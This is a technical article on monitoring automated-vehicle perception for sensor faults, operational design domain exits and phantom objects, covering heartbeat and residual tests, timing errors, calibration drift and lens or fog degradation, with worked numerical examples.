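# Detecting sensor failure, operational design domain exit and phantom objects in automated vehicle perception

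## How an automated vehicle perceives, and what a monitor checks

An automated vehicle's perception system turns sensor data into a description of the road, the free space on it and the surrounding objects. The vehicle steers and brakes based on this description, so an error in it can cause a driving error. Errors can arise when a sensor fails or loses performance, or when the vehicle enters conditions it was not designed for. Perception can also report an object that isn't there, which engineers call a phantom object, a ghost or a false positive detection. To catch these problems, developers add monitors, which are separate functions that check during the drive whether perception is reliable.

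### From the sensors to the planner

A driverless shuttle is travelling at 50 km/h along a dry city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 40 metres ahead. The shuttle's cameras, radar and lidar each register the scene differently.

A camera records the brightness and colour of light in a grid of pixels. Its images are the best data for telling a pedestrian from a post, but a single camera does not measure distance directly, and darkness, glare or a dirty lens degrades the image. Radar transmits radio waves and times their echoes to measure distance. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Radar works at night and is less affected by rain and fog than a camera, but it resolves direction coarsely, and metal surfaces can reflect its waves along indirect paths. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional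 cloud of points. It locates these points precisely, but fog, spray and snow scatter its light, and dark or mirror-like surfaces may return very little of it.

Perception uses these data to work out where the vehicle is, what else is nearby, and where those things are. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman place this step between sensing and control, and note that the leading systems often use deep neural networks for it. These models learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

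Detection usually comes first. A network processes the camera image and outputs a box around the pedestrian, a class and a confidence score, while a second detector searches the lidar points for obstacles. Tracking links detections from successive measurements to identify them as one person walking towards the shuttle's lane at a certain speed. Fusion combines the information from the different sensors. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives a very small example of this chain, with a lidar-based obstacle detector, a camera-based one, and a fusion module that combines their two sets of obstacles into a third. The order varies in real systems, and some merge the raw data before detection.

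The planner, the software that chooses path and speed, typically receives only the resulting list of objects, not the images. An entry might record a pedestrian, her distance ahead, and that she is crossing at walking pace. If she is missing from the list, the planner may choose a path straight through her. This error is called a missed object, or false negative detection. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which nothing has broken. A network trained on a street-scene dataset with no category for dogs cannot correctly classify a dog crossing the road.

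A phantom object is the opposite error. The standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) includes a case in which an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

### Who else is watching the road

That braking system is a driver assistance feature, so a human is supposed to be watching as well. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the customary scale of automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver watches the road and steps in when something goes wrong. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 ADS can still rely on a user who is ready to take over. A Level 4 ADS must bring itself to a minimal risk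 condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a suitable place.

*UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) leaves the driver responsible throughout the use of a driver assistance system. It allows for the system failing to recognise certain environmental conditions, because the driver is there to compensate.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, ties every automated driving system (ADS) to an operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, traffic, location and time conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. The original text, which the Commission has since amended, lists conditions that the system must recognise, including rain and snow, fog, light intensity, time of day, lane markings and road category. An ODD exit occurs when at least one actual condition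 falls outside the limits, whether or not the system detects it. The ADS has to detect an exit when it occurs, and the Commission also requires it to anticipate exits.

We can therefore learn a lot from accidents with driver-assistance systems about how sensors and detectors go wrong, but less about what an automated vehicle should do next, because the response in those systems is to alert the driver.

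### What a monitor has to work with

Ferreira and colleagues define a safety monitor as a component that checks whether the system violates specific safety properties and triggers corrective action if it does. Traditional monitors often checked the system's decisions and assumed that the perception output was correct. For instance, an industrial robot must not hit a person, so its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. The monitor can check this rule directly from the laser reading, but no raw signal shows as directly whether an image contains a pedestrian, and a neural network can return a wrong answer with high confidence.

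Test datasets include ground truth, a record of what was really there, but a monitor on a public road has no such record. According to Yatbaz and colleagues, it can use the raw sensor data, intermediate results inside the perception software, the software's final output, or some mixture of these. Antonante and colleagues note that engineers can rarely measure whether a perception module is failing, but they can test whether its output is plausible and agrees with other outputs. Every monitor therefore needs a substitute for ground truth, and the choice of substitute largely determines which problems it can find.

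Regulators also use "monitoring" to mean the supervision of whole fleets. Under the first global UN rules for ADSs, adopted in June 2026, manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, according to UN News (2026). An on-board monitor must react much faster, before the shuttle reaches the pedestrian.

### Broken, or working as built

A self-test can detect a broken wire but not a design that is wrong for the situation, and the car industry covers these two problems with different standards.

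ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, in which an electrical or electronic system departs from its intended behaviour. *Driving safety forward*, from the British standards body BSI, spells out the standard's assumption that the system's nominal performance is acceptably safe. ISO 21448 deals with cases where this assumption fails, which can happen even when every component works correctly. It attributes these cases to functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign nobody provided for, or limits of the technology, such as a sensor's restricted range. An insufficiency can cause harm only when a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's emergency braking example, the system misclassifies a sign as a vehicle. The inaccurate classification is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that make the sign look like a vehicle are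 the triggering condition.

The European Commission makes much the same distinction. It reserves "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and uses "operational safety" for hazards that arise without a system fault, such as false and missed detections. It lists fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among the disturbances.

The distinction between faults and functional insufficiencies is not entirely clear. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but separates them because they call for different measures. Antonante and colleagues use "fault" for both, so they would say a network has a fault if it runs flawlessly but misjudges an out-of-distribution input (data unlike the data it learned from). An ice-covered sensor is also hard to classify, because its hardware has no defect but it delivers little useful data. "Sensor degradation"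 is the better term for this, with "sensor fault" kept for defects in the sensor, its mounting, its timing or its data link.

A malfunction is a departure from the design, so a monitor can check for one by comparing the system's behavior with its design. For example, it can check whether a radar delivers measurements at the fixed intervals it should. A functional insufficiency involves no departure from the design, so the emergency braking system that brakes for a road sign can pass every self-test while doing so.

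### Three questions, three references

Monitoring can be divided into three questions, one each for sensor failure, operational design domain exit and phantom objects. The questions differ most in what the monitor uses in place of ground truth.

| Question | Reference for the check | Usual time scale | Harm if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensor:** is this measurement trustworthy? | The sensor's expected behaviour: timing, signal quality, self-diagnosis, agreement with sensors that cover the same area | Milliseconds to seconds for a fault; minutes or longer for a build-up of dirt | Perception works from false or missing data and may miss real objects; a false alarm removes a healthy sensor |
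| **ODD:** are these the conditions that the designers intended? | The permitted conditions, compared with those that the vehicle observes | Seconds to minutes; earlier where a map shows the boundary ahead | The vehicle drives on without assurance that it can still stop safely; a false alarm ends a trip for no reason |
| **Object:** is the reported object there? | Other sensors, earlier measurements, the map, and what is physically possible | Tenths of a second, before hard braking begins | The vehicle brakes for nothing and risks a rear-end collision, or dismisses a real object and hits it |

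The time scales are rough estimates based on how fast each quantity changes. The Commission's definitions give time constants only for driving functions. These are milliseconds for steering inputs and emergency braking, and seconds for lane choice and overtaking.

The object question usually leaves the least time, as the pedestrian scene shows. At 50 km/h the shuttle covers about 13.9 metres each second. The Commission wants a minimal risk manoeuvre, the stop that ends in a minimal risk condition, to stay within a deceleration of 4 m/s² where possible. At that rate the stopping distance is v²/2a = 13.9²/(2 × 4), or about 24 metres. That leaves 16 of the original 40 metres, or little more than a second, for everything from the camera exposure to the planner's decision. Harder braking in an emergency would leave some more time.

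Computing time is a small part of this. In a driving simulator, the monitors that Antonante and colleagues built typically ran in under five milliseconds. Waiting for further evidence takes far longer. A check that needs three more measurements from a sensor that takes ten per second adds 0.3 seconds, during which the shuttle travels about four metres.

The harm from a wrong answer to the ODD question is less visible, because the vehicle may keep driving normally. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical ADS that has left its ODD unnoticed and can still drive, but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. This has no effect until a second problem arises, when the vehicle is in an undefined state and whether it can stop safely may be a matter of luck. Near a boundary, the system could leave and re-enter its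 ODD many times without detecting it.

The object question is the only one of the three where either wrong answer can directly cause a collision. A strict filter removes phantoms, but it also removes some real objects with weak evidence. The filter checks only the objects that perception reports, so it cannot by itself find a pedestrian that perception missed.

The definition of the ODD can blur the line between sensor failure and ODD exit. ISO counts the system's own condition, including its sensing capabilities, as part of the ODD, so a badly degraded lidar would by itself be an ODD exit. The Commission lists only external conditions, and its regulation sets separate requirements for ODD boundaries and for failures. Keeping the two separate suits monitoring better because a dirty lens and a road outside the ODD produce different evidence, although some cases, especially fog, can count as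 both.

### Why the wrong monitor stays silent

Suppose the shuttle's front camera freezes on a sunny afternoon and keeps delivering its last image, an empty street. An ODD monitor that checks weather, light, position and road type finds every condition met. A phantom check finds no suspicious object because the image shows no objects. The failure is detectable in the data stream because the pixel values have stopped changing.

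In another example, in the same sunshine, an automated truck follows a diversion from a motorway onto a narrow road without lane markings, a type of road outside its ODD. Its sensors are clean and deliver data on time, and every car they report is real. Sensor checks and object checks both correctly pass, even though the truck should not be operating on that road.

Snow makes it harder to tell whether a truck is within its operational design domain (ODD), because the ODD monitor then depends on perception. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through an ODD exit for automated trucks that drive between fixed hubs. Its safety argument separates the claim that the system classifies the conditions correctly from the claim that it compares them properly with the permitted ones. If the truck does not recognise heavy snowfall as heavy, a correct comparison will still place it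 inside its ODD. The paper therefore proposes tracking how often snowfall detection misses snow.

Phantom objects can appear even in clear weather with a working sensor. For example, a radar can receive an echo reflected off a metal barrier and report a car where the road is empty. The radar's self-diagnosis finds no fault because the radar did measure an echo, and the conditions are well within the operational design domain (ODD).

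Even two monitors that check perception itself can miss the same mistake. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines two such monitors, both tested on real vehicles. The first compares several perception models and excludes any that deviates strongly from the others. The second checks for objects unlike the training data, and when it raises an alarm, the vehicle switches to a simpler lidar method that fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. The paper mentions that perception must avoid mistaking a picture of a car on a billboard for a real car. If all the models made that mistake together, the comparison would show no disagreement; Yatbaz and colleagues point out that such methods assume there are enough correct answers to expose the wrong ones. The second monitor might also miss the mistake, because a good photograph of a car looks much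 like the cars in the training data.

Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors. Unfamiliarity also does not always coincide with an ODD exit. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, points out that the limits written for a whole system do not always match the limits of a learned model's training data. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer scenes may encounter people in heavy winter coats on a dry, well-lit street that satisfies every written condition.

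## Faulty sensors: missing, frozen, late or misaligned data

A monitor can detect many sensor faults by comparing the data with what the sensor is designed to produce, without any information about the road ahead. But some faults can put a car in the wrong lane even though the data look normal.

ISO 26262 distinguishes faults, errors and failures, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to cameras, lidar and radar. A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a loose lidar bracket. An error is a resulting wrong value, such as a point cloud rotated by half a degree. A failure occurs when a component stops doing its job, for instance when perception no longer places cars in their true lanes. A monitor mostly checks for errors, because it cannot inspect the bracket and should raise an alarm before the failure.

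### What the data show

Possenti and colleagues sort faults by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software inside the sensor, and combinations of these. That order suits the engineer who has to repair or redesign a sensor. A monitor receives only the data, and a frozen image looks the same whether the camera chip, the cable or the driver software caused it. For monitoring it is more useful to sort faults by symptom. (Sensor degradation through dirt, glare or fog needs checks of its own.)

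| Symptom | Possible causes | Main checks | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing or damaged messages** | Power loss, broken cable, interference, failing timing electronics | Heartbeat, message counter, checksum | Wrong content in an intact message |
| **Frozen data** | Software that keeps resending an old image | Comparison of consecutive frames | An image that freezes only in part |
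| **Noise or bias** | Dead pixels, ageing laser, weak radar amplifier | Built-in self-test, residual test | A small or slowly growing error |
| **Wrong time** | Drifting clock, overloaded computer, slow network | Clock comparison, limit on data age | A delay before the sensor stamps the data |
| **Lost calibration** | Bumps, vibration, temperature changes | Comparison with another sensor, vehicle motion or fixed road features | Two sensors that shift together |

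### Missing, damaged and frozen data

A heartbeat is a message that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Sensor data can serve the same purpose. A monitor restarts a timer at every message and raises an alarm if the timer runs out. A camera that takes 20 images per second should deliver one every 50 milliseconds, so a timer set to 120 milliseconds will run out if two images in a row are lost, but not if only one is.

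The sender can also number its messages so that the receiver can detect a loss from a jump in the numbering. A four-bit counter returns to its starting value after 16 messages, so losing exactly 16 in a row leaves no jump, but by then the timer has run out. To detect changes to the content, the sender calculates a short number, called a checksum, from each message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that something changed on the way. An eight-bit checksum has 256 possible values, so roughly one randomly garbled message in 256 would still pass. Longer checksums reduce that share.

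All three checks concern the delivery of the data. A camera that keeps sending the same image in new, correctly numbered messages passes all three, and the fault can be detected only by checking the image content.

In *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), Hu, an engineer at General Motors, tested such content checks using 50 front-camera frames from a real vehicle and a neural network that detects objects in them. One check measures the variance of the pixels within a frame. When Hu replaced a frame with zeros, the variance fell to about 8 × 10⁻⁹, and the monitor reported missing data. Another check measures the mean squared difference between consecutive frames. When Hu repeated frame 10 twenty times, the difference was zero from the first repeat onwards, so the monitor reported the freeze at the first repeat. This took about half a second because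 the computer needed 0.49 seconds per frame.

Hu also delayed the processing of one frame, which took 1.38 seconds, and the monitor flagged the delay. The experiment shows that simple checks can tell these faults apart, but Hu injected each of the three faults only once, far too few times to estimate a detection rate.

The timing check is also limited because it measures the time from when a frame enters the network to when the result comes out. It produces no value until the result exists, and none at all if the network hangs completely. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore calls for detecting a missed deadline while the computation is still running, early enough for the vehicle to begin a safe stop. In Hu's test, a timer with a 0.6-second limit would have raised the alarm 0.78 seconds sooner.

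The effects of lost frames can outlast the gap. In the driving software that *ADPerf* (2025) examined, the tracker treats an obstacle as gone if it receives no detection for more than a second. When the obstacle is detected again, it has no motion history, so the software predicts its path badly and has to replan repeatedly. The simulated car "froze" as a result. A monitor that counts only the frames now arriving would report that the sensor had recovered while the tracker was still rebuilding motion histories.

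Detecting noise and bias requires checking the sensor's internals. In a built-in self-test, the sensor checks its own supply voltage, temperature, laser power or scanning speed. A camera's image chip can output a known test pattern, and a radar can feed a known signal through its receiver. Such tests suit several of the hardware faults that Possenti and colleagues list: an ageing laser diode shortens a lidar's range, wear in the scanner narrows its field of view, and a failing amplifier weakens a radar's echoes. They found less published work on hardware faults in radars than in cameras or lidars.

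### Data with the wrong time

Every measurement has two times: when the sensor took it and when it reached the computer. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a radar message that the sensor stamps at 1.000 seconds and the computer receives at 1.030 seconds. If software treats the measurement as current, it places the object where it was 30 milliseconds earlier.

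Suppose that the delay is 100 milliseconds and that the vehicle and an oncoming car approach each other at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

position error = closing speed × age of the data = 30 m/s × 0.1 s = 3 m

The system places the car three metres farther away than it is. This error arises when old data carries a fresh timestamp or when the software ignores the timestamp. Late data with a correct timestamp need not cause it, because the software can keep a short history of past estimates, insert the measurement at its proper place and calculate forward to the present.

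Comparing clocks is the direct defence against timing errors. Protocols such as the Precision Time Protocol keep the sensors' clocks close to a common time, and a monitor can measure the remaining difference. The monitor can also calculate the age of data on arrival from its timestamp and reject data that is too old. A change in the usual age is an early warning of a timing problem. These checks only detect delays that occur after the sensor timestamps the data. If a camera's internal image processor takes 100 milliseconds and the timestamp is added at the end, the checks miss that delay. Engineers can correct for the delay if it is known and constant, but not if it changes unpredictably.

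Wrong timestamps can also mislead fusion software. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a common rule for pairing camera and lidar messages, which accepts any pair whose timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance. Because the rule compares reported times, a wrong timestamp can cause it to match an image and a point cloud from different moments.

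Even a correct timestamp can be too coarse if it covers a whole lidar scan. *CATS-V2V* (2025) notes that a rotating lidar measures one direction after another, so each direction in a scan has a slightly different time. At 20 scans per second, the first and last points are almost 50 milliseconds apart. In that time, the distance to an object closing at 30 m/s shrinks by up to 1.5 metres. This driving dataset therefore matches each camera image to the part of the scan in that camera's view.

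Comparison with a second sensor may reveal a delay that clock checks miss. In the example, a radar with correct timing would report the oncoming car three metres nearer than the late lidar does. The disagreement caused by a timing error grows with closing speed and disappears when nothing moves, so a test in a parked car with still surroundings would not find it.

### Lost calibration

A perception system needs each sensor's extrinsic calibration, which is its position and orientation on the vehicle. Engineers measure this before the vehicle goes into service, but temperature changes and vibration can alter it later. The fault models in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) include a camera that bumpy roads have knocked out of position.

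A small angle matters at a distance. If a lidar has turned 0.5 degrees to one side (a yaw error), an object 100 metres ahead shifts sideways by

100 m × tan(0.5°) ≈ 0.87 m

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of room on each side. The yaw error is just enough to make its edge appear to cross the lane marking. A car in the next lane may then seem to intrude into the automated vehicle's lane, causing the vehicle to brake for no reason. With the opposite error, a car straight ahead may seem to be moving out of the way.

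A self-test inside the lidar would not find this error, because the lidar correctly measures angles relative to its own housing. The error is in the rotation that the perception software uses to convert those angles into directions relative to the vehicle. A tilt sensor in the housing could detect a change in pitch or roll by measuring the direction of gravity, but it could not detect a change in yaw, which leaves that direction unchanged. Heartbeats, checksums and clock comparisons would not find the error either.

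A monitor can detect a lidar that has turned out of alignment in three ways. First, it can project the lidar points onto the camera image and test whether the edges of objects line up. Second, it can use the vehicle's own motion. When the vehicle drives straight, a post directly ahead should get closer without moving sideways, but a turned lidar makes it appear to drift to one side. Third, if the vehicle has a map of fixed road features such as lane markings, posts and walls, the monitor can compare the lidar data with the map. The software may compensate for the yaw error by estimating the wrong heading for the vehicle, which makes the data fit the map. The vehicle then seems to travel slightly sideways, which the monitor can test for.

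Comparing two sensors with each other can't reveal a misalignment they share. If the camera and lidar are mounted on the same roof rack and the whole rack turns, their data still agree, but both sensors point the wrong way. Detecting this requires a comparison with the vehicle's motion or the road.

### Residual tests

Many of these comparisons use the residual test. For example, a lidar might measure the distance to a car ahead ten times per second.

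1. **Predict the measurement.** The last distance was 60 metres and the gap is closing at 10 m/s, so the next reading should be 59 metres. The prediction can also come from another sensor.
2. **Subtract.** The lidar reports 60.2 metres. The difference, called the residual or innovation, is 1.2 metres.
3. **Scale by the expected error.** If the prediction is typically off by 0.3 metres and the lidar by 0.4, and the two errors are independent, the expected error of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres. The residual is 2.4 times as large.
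4. **Compare with a threshold.** The square of 2.4 is 5.76. A healthy sensor stays below 6.63 in 99% of cases, so this reading passes.
5. **Require persistence.** The monitor raises an alarm only if several readings exceed the threshold within a short time.

For several quantities at once, such as distance and direction, the test uses

d² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r, with r = z − ẑ

Here z is the measurement, ẑ the prediction, r the residual and S its covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors usually are and how they vary together. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls d² the normalized innovation squared. It follows a chi-square distribution if the sensor is healthy, the model is right and the errors are normally distributed. For two measured quantities, the 99% threshold is 9.21.

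If the prediction comes from a radar with correct timing, the three-metre timing error gives a residual six times the expected error and a d² of 36, far above the threshold for one quantity. If the prediction comes from the lidar's own earlier readings, and these were also 100 milliseconds late, the prediction and the measurement contain the same error, which cancels out and leaves a residual close to zero. Checking the lidar against its own earlier readings can therefore detect when a delay begins, but not a delay that was there from the start.

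A higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed alarms and detection delay. When the test checks two quantities, a healthy sensor's test value exceeds a threshold T with probability e^(−T/2). The table applies this formula to ten measurements per second with independent errors.

| Alarm rule | One false alarm about every | Residual needed, in expected errors | Extra delay for a large fault |
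|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 9.21 | 10 seconds | 3.0 | None |
| One reading above 13.8 | 100 seconds | 3.7 | None |
| One reading above 27.6 | 28 hours | 5.3 | None |
| Three readings in a row above 9.21 | 28 hours | 3.0 | 0.2 seconds |

A high threshold detects large faults quickly but misses moderate ones. Requiring several consecutive readings above a lower threshold keeps the test sensitive but delays the alarm, and the delay is longest for faults near the threshold. If a fault pushes half the readings above 9.21 on average, a rule that requires one such reading takes an average of two readings to raise the alarm, while a rule that requires three in a row takes an average of 14, or 1.4 seconds. At 30 m/s, the vehicle travels 42 metres in that time.

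Even one false alarm in 28 hours is a lot for a fleet. A thousand vehicles with one such sensor each would produce a false alarm about every 100 seconds. The true rate would probably be higher, since real errors are not independent. For example, one shiny truck can distort many readings in a row.

A monitor can also use several thresholds. The autonomous racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) enters a degraded mode when any residual passes a lower limit. It makes an emergency stop when the residuals for both satellite positioning and lidar are critical, but not when only the satellite positioning residual is. The rule appears to count how often a residual exceeds its limit within a time window, so one good reading does not reset the count as it would if the rule required consecutive violations.

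A large residual shows only that a prediction and a measurement disagree. *A Controlled Simulation Study of Degeneracy-Aware Pose Fusion in Confined Metal Compartments* (2026) notes that the cause may be broken hardware, unfavourable geometry, mismatched points or a poor prediction. Antonante and colleagues therefore separate fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which finds the faulty component.

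### How well calibration monitors perform

Two recent experiments tested learned calibration monitors by adding artificial errors to recorded drives. In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) trained a network to decide whether a camera image and the lidar points projected onto it line up. They trained it on 39,011 frames of KITTI, a public driving dataset, and tested it on another 4,541. The network flagged 97.99% of the samples misaligned by rotations of 0.5 to 1 degree, with no false alarms. An earlier detector used for comparison flagged 99.96%, but more than a fifth of its alarms were false.

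The network raised no false alarms, but the aligned test samples contained errors of at most 0.1 degrees and five millimetres, so it only had to separate clearly good calibration from clearly bad. Sensors on the road will pass through the range in between, where they might be 0.3 degrees off. The test drive also came from the same car as the training data, and a different arrangement of sensors could give other results. The network still detected 88% of cases when the team altered the camera's internal parameters, such as focal length, by 3 to 5%, a fault that its training did not include.

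The method compares two sensors, so it has the roof-rack problem. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) avoids this by testing the lidar against the vehicle's motion. The software estimates how each point on a stationary object moves from scan to scan, and a neural network looks for the sideways bias that a rotated lidar causes. The researchers used nuScenes, another public dataset, and rotated its points by 0.5 to 5 degrees.

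FlowCalib flagged 79.72% of the samples with errors of 0.5 to 1 degree and 90.27% of those with errors of 2 to 5 degrees. A 2-degree error shifts an object at 100 metres by 3.5 metres, a full lane width. FlowCalib found 95.73% of pure yaw errors but only 24.73% of pure pitch errors, in which the lidar tilts up or down. A pitch error moves all the points up or down together and leaves a less distinctive pattern. Existing methods that measure pitch and roll against the road surface could catch the pitch errors that FlowCalib misses.

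False alarms are the larger obstacle. FlowCalib wrongly flagged 187 of 714 aligned samples, or 26%. It makes one decision per keyframe, or two per second in nuScenes, so an aligned lidar would trigger a false alarm about every two seconds if the vehicle acted on each decision. A misaligned sensor stays misaligned, so a monitor could collect decisions over several minutes before it reacts. How much this would help depends on whether the errors are scattered or recur on the same kind of road, which the experiment did not measure. The researchers also used the dataset's ground truth to remove moving objects, whereas a vehicle on the road would have to recognise them using data from the lidar under test.

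Neither experiment measured detection latency, the time from the start of a misalignment to an alarm. The network in *Cal or No Cal?* needs 26.5 milliseconds of computing time for each decision on a powerful data-centre processor. Measuring latency would have required recordings in which a sensor starts out aligned and then moves. Such data are scarce. Possenti and colleagues observe that the datasets for difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and contain few hardware or calibration faults.

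### Why slow drift is harder to catch than sudden loss

When a cable breaks, the data stop and a timer runs out within a fraction of a second. Drift is harder to detect because it is gradual. If a lidar's alignment shifts by half a degree over ten hours of driving, at ten scans per second, the shift is spread over 360,000 scans. The change from one scan to the next is about a millionth of a degree, which is too small to detect by comparing consecutive scans.

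Comparing the lidar with the camera works better, but this also has trouble detecting the error while it is small. If the two sensors normally disagree by about 0.2 degrees on an object's direction, a lidar drift of 0.1 degrees alone contributes only 0.25 to d². Even the full half degree contributes 6.25, just under the 99% threshold of 6.63. A threshold low enough to catch such errors in single readings would cause constant false alarms.

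Averaging makes drift easier to detect because it reduces random error without removing the drift. Over 100 independent comparisons, the expected error of the average falls from 0.2 to 0.2/√100 = 0.02 degrees, one-fifth of a 0.1-degree drift. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends a moving average of d² for each sensor and describes a robot whose camera values gradually rise as heat shifts the alignment of camera and lidar over weeks. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) uses windows of past residuals for the same purpose in spacecraft. Averaging the signed residuals is more sensitive to a steady shift than averaging their squares, because random errors to the left and right offset each other when their signs are kept.

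Averages react slowly, which is acceptable for drift but not for a broken cable, so a vehicle needs both fast and slow tests. Averaging also cannot remove an error in the reference. If the camera drifts in the same direction as the lidar, the average difference between them stays near zero no matter how long the monitor runs.

Software that adapts to its sensors can also hide drift. A fusion system may treat the misalignment as an unknown, estimate it continuously and correct for it. This keeps the measurements useful, but it also keeps the residuals small, so the monitor should track the size of the correction too. A wrong correction can also cause harm. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp point out that common methods always adjust the lidar points to fit the camera, even when the camera is the sensor that moved. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026)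 studies a module that is meant to hold back a correction when its confidence is unreliable, and tests it on artificial drift. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists continuous self-calibration as an open research problem. No one has yet combined the existing parts into a service that gives the planner a running estimate of how reliable each sensor's geometry is.

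## Blocked, dirty or blinded sensors

A camera with mud on its lens may still be working correctly. The image chip records the light that reaches it, the processor adds a correct timestamp, and every message arrives complete and in order, so the electronic checks all pass. Hu's variance check for missing images would probably pass too, because a picture of the back of a mud splash still has noise and a few lighter patches in it.

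Degradation can come from something on the sensor, such as mud, ice, insects or water drops, or from something in front of it, such as fog, dust, spray or low sun. A washer or heater can often remove dirt and ice. In fog, the vehicle can only slow down, stop or rely on a different kind of sensor. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes a similar distinction in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the carmaker Tesla. NHTSA limits the term "reduced visibility conditions" to those that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with light shining into the camera.

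### Signs of degradation in each sensor

Every sign of degradation has a harmless scene that resembles it, and these scenes cause many of a detector's false alarms.

| Sign | Typical cause | Harmless scene that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera:** low contrast | Fog, dust, a film of dirt | Snow-covered field, plain wall, dusk |
| **Camera:** saturated area | Low sun, oncoming headlights | Tunnel exit, for a moment |
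| **Camera:** patch that never changes | Mud, ice, an insect | The car's own bonnet; any view from a parked car |
| **Lidar:** fewer or weaker returns | Dirty window, fog | Open country, wet road surface |
| **Lidar:** many weak points close by | Fog, spray, falling snow | Roadside bushes |
| **Radar:** expected reflections missing | Ice, wet snow or mud on the cover | Empty desert road |

Fog lowers contrast in a camera image because it scatters light out of the path between object and lens and scatters daylight into it. The loss grows with distance:

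C(d) = C₀ e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the object's contrast seen from close up, d is its distance, and β measures how dense the fog is. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, or about 3/β. If the visibility is 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre, and a pedestrian 50 metres ahead keeps only 22% of her contrast.

Glare affects a camera image in two ways. Where the sun's image falls on the chip, the pixels reach their maximum value and record everything as the same white. Elsewhere, light scattered inside the lens or by a dirty windscreen adds brightness across the picture, which reduces contrast. For example, a dark coat with a brightness of 20 units against a road of 100 has a contrast of 80%. If scattered light adds 300 units to both, the values become 320 and 400, and the contrast falls to 20%. If the camera then cuts its exposure to a quarter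 to avoid overexposure, the difference between coat and road shrinks from 80 units to 20 and may get lost in noise. The vehicle can calculate from the time, its position and its heading when a low sun will be in front of a camera, although clouds and buildings may block it.

When the car moves, almost every part of the camera image changes within seconds, but a patch of mud on the lens stays in the same place in the image. A monitor can therefore detect mud by recording how much each small area of the image has varied over the last minute and flagging areas that hardly varied. This also catches a partly frozen image, which a comparison of whole frames can miss. Engineers have to exclude the bonnet from the check and suspend the check when the car stops. The check misses water drops because they run across the lens and bend the changing light behind them, so a monitor also has to look for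 local blur.

A lidar's light passes through the protective window twice, on the way out and on the way back, so a film of dirt that lets 70% through leaves 49% of the signal. The monitor can check for this loss in returns from known surfaces, such as the road a few metres ahead. Wet asphalt makes this check unreliable because it reflects the pulses forward like a mirror and sends little light back even to a clean lidar. Some dirt is easier to detect because it reflects light straight back, producing a return at almost zero distance. Fog makes distant points disappear and produces weak points in the first few metres, which perception can mistake for an object.

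Automotive radar uses waves about four millimetres long, far larger than a fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens them, but wet snow or slush on the radar's cover does weaken them. A completely blocked radar reports no objects, just as it would on an empty road, so the monitor has to check for echoes that the radar should be receiving, such as those from a guardrail on the map or a car that the camera is tracking 60 metres ahead. On a desert road with no traffic, there may be no expected echoes for several minutes, and the monitor can neither raise an alarm with confidence nor confirm that the radar works.

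### Building a degradation detector

One way to build a detector is to train an image classifier. People label thousands of camera images, often tile by tile, as clean, partly covered or opaque, or by condition, such as fog or glare. A neural network trained on these labels scores each new image or tile, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A classifier can learn to recognize a dried splash or a film of salt, which are hard to describe in a formula. Its accuracy depends on its training examples, though, and airborne dust is much rarer than rain in ordinary driving recordings.

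The threshold trades false alarms against delay, as in a residual test. Dirt that builds up over an hour leaves time for a slow test, but a car that enters a dust cloud at 30 m/s travels 90 metres in three seconds, so dust clouds and tunnel exits need a fast test.

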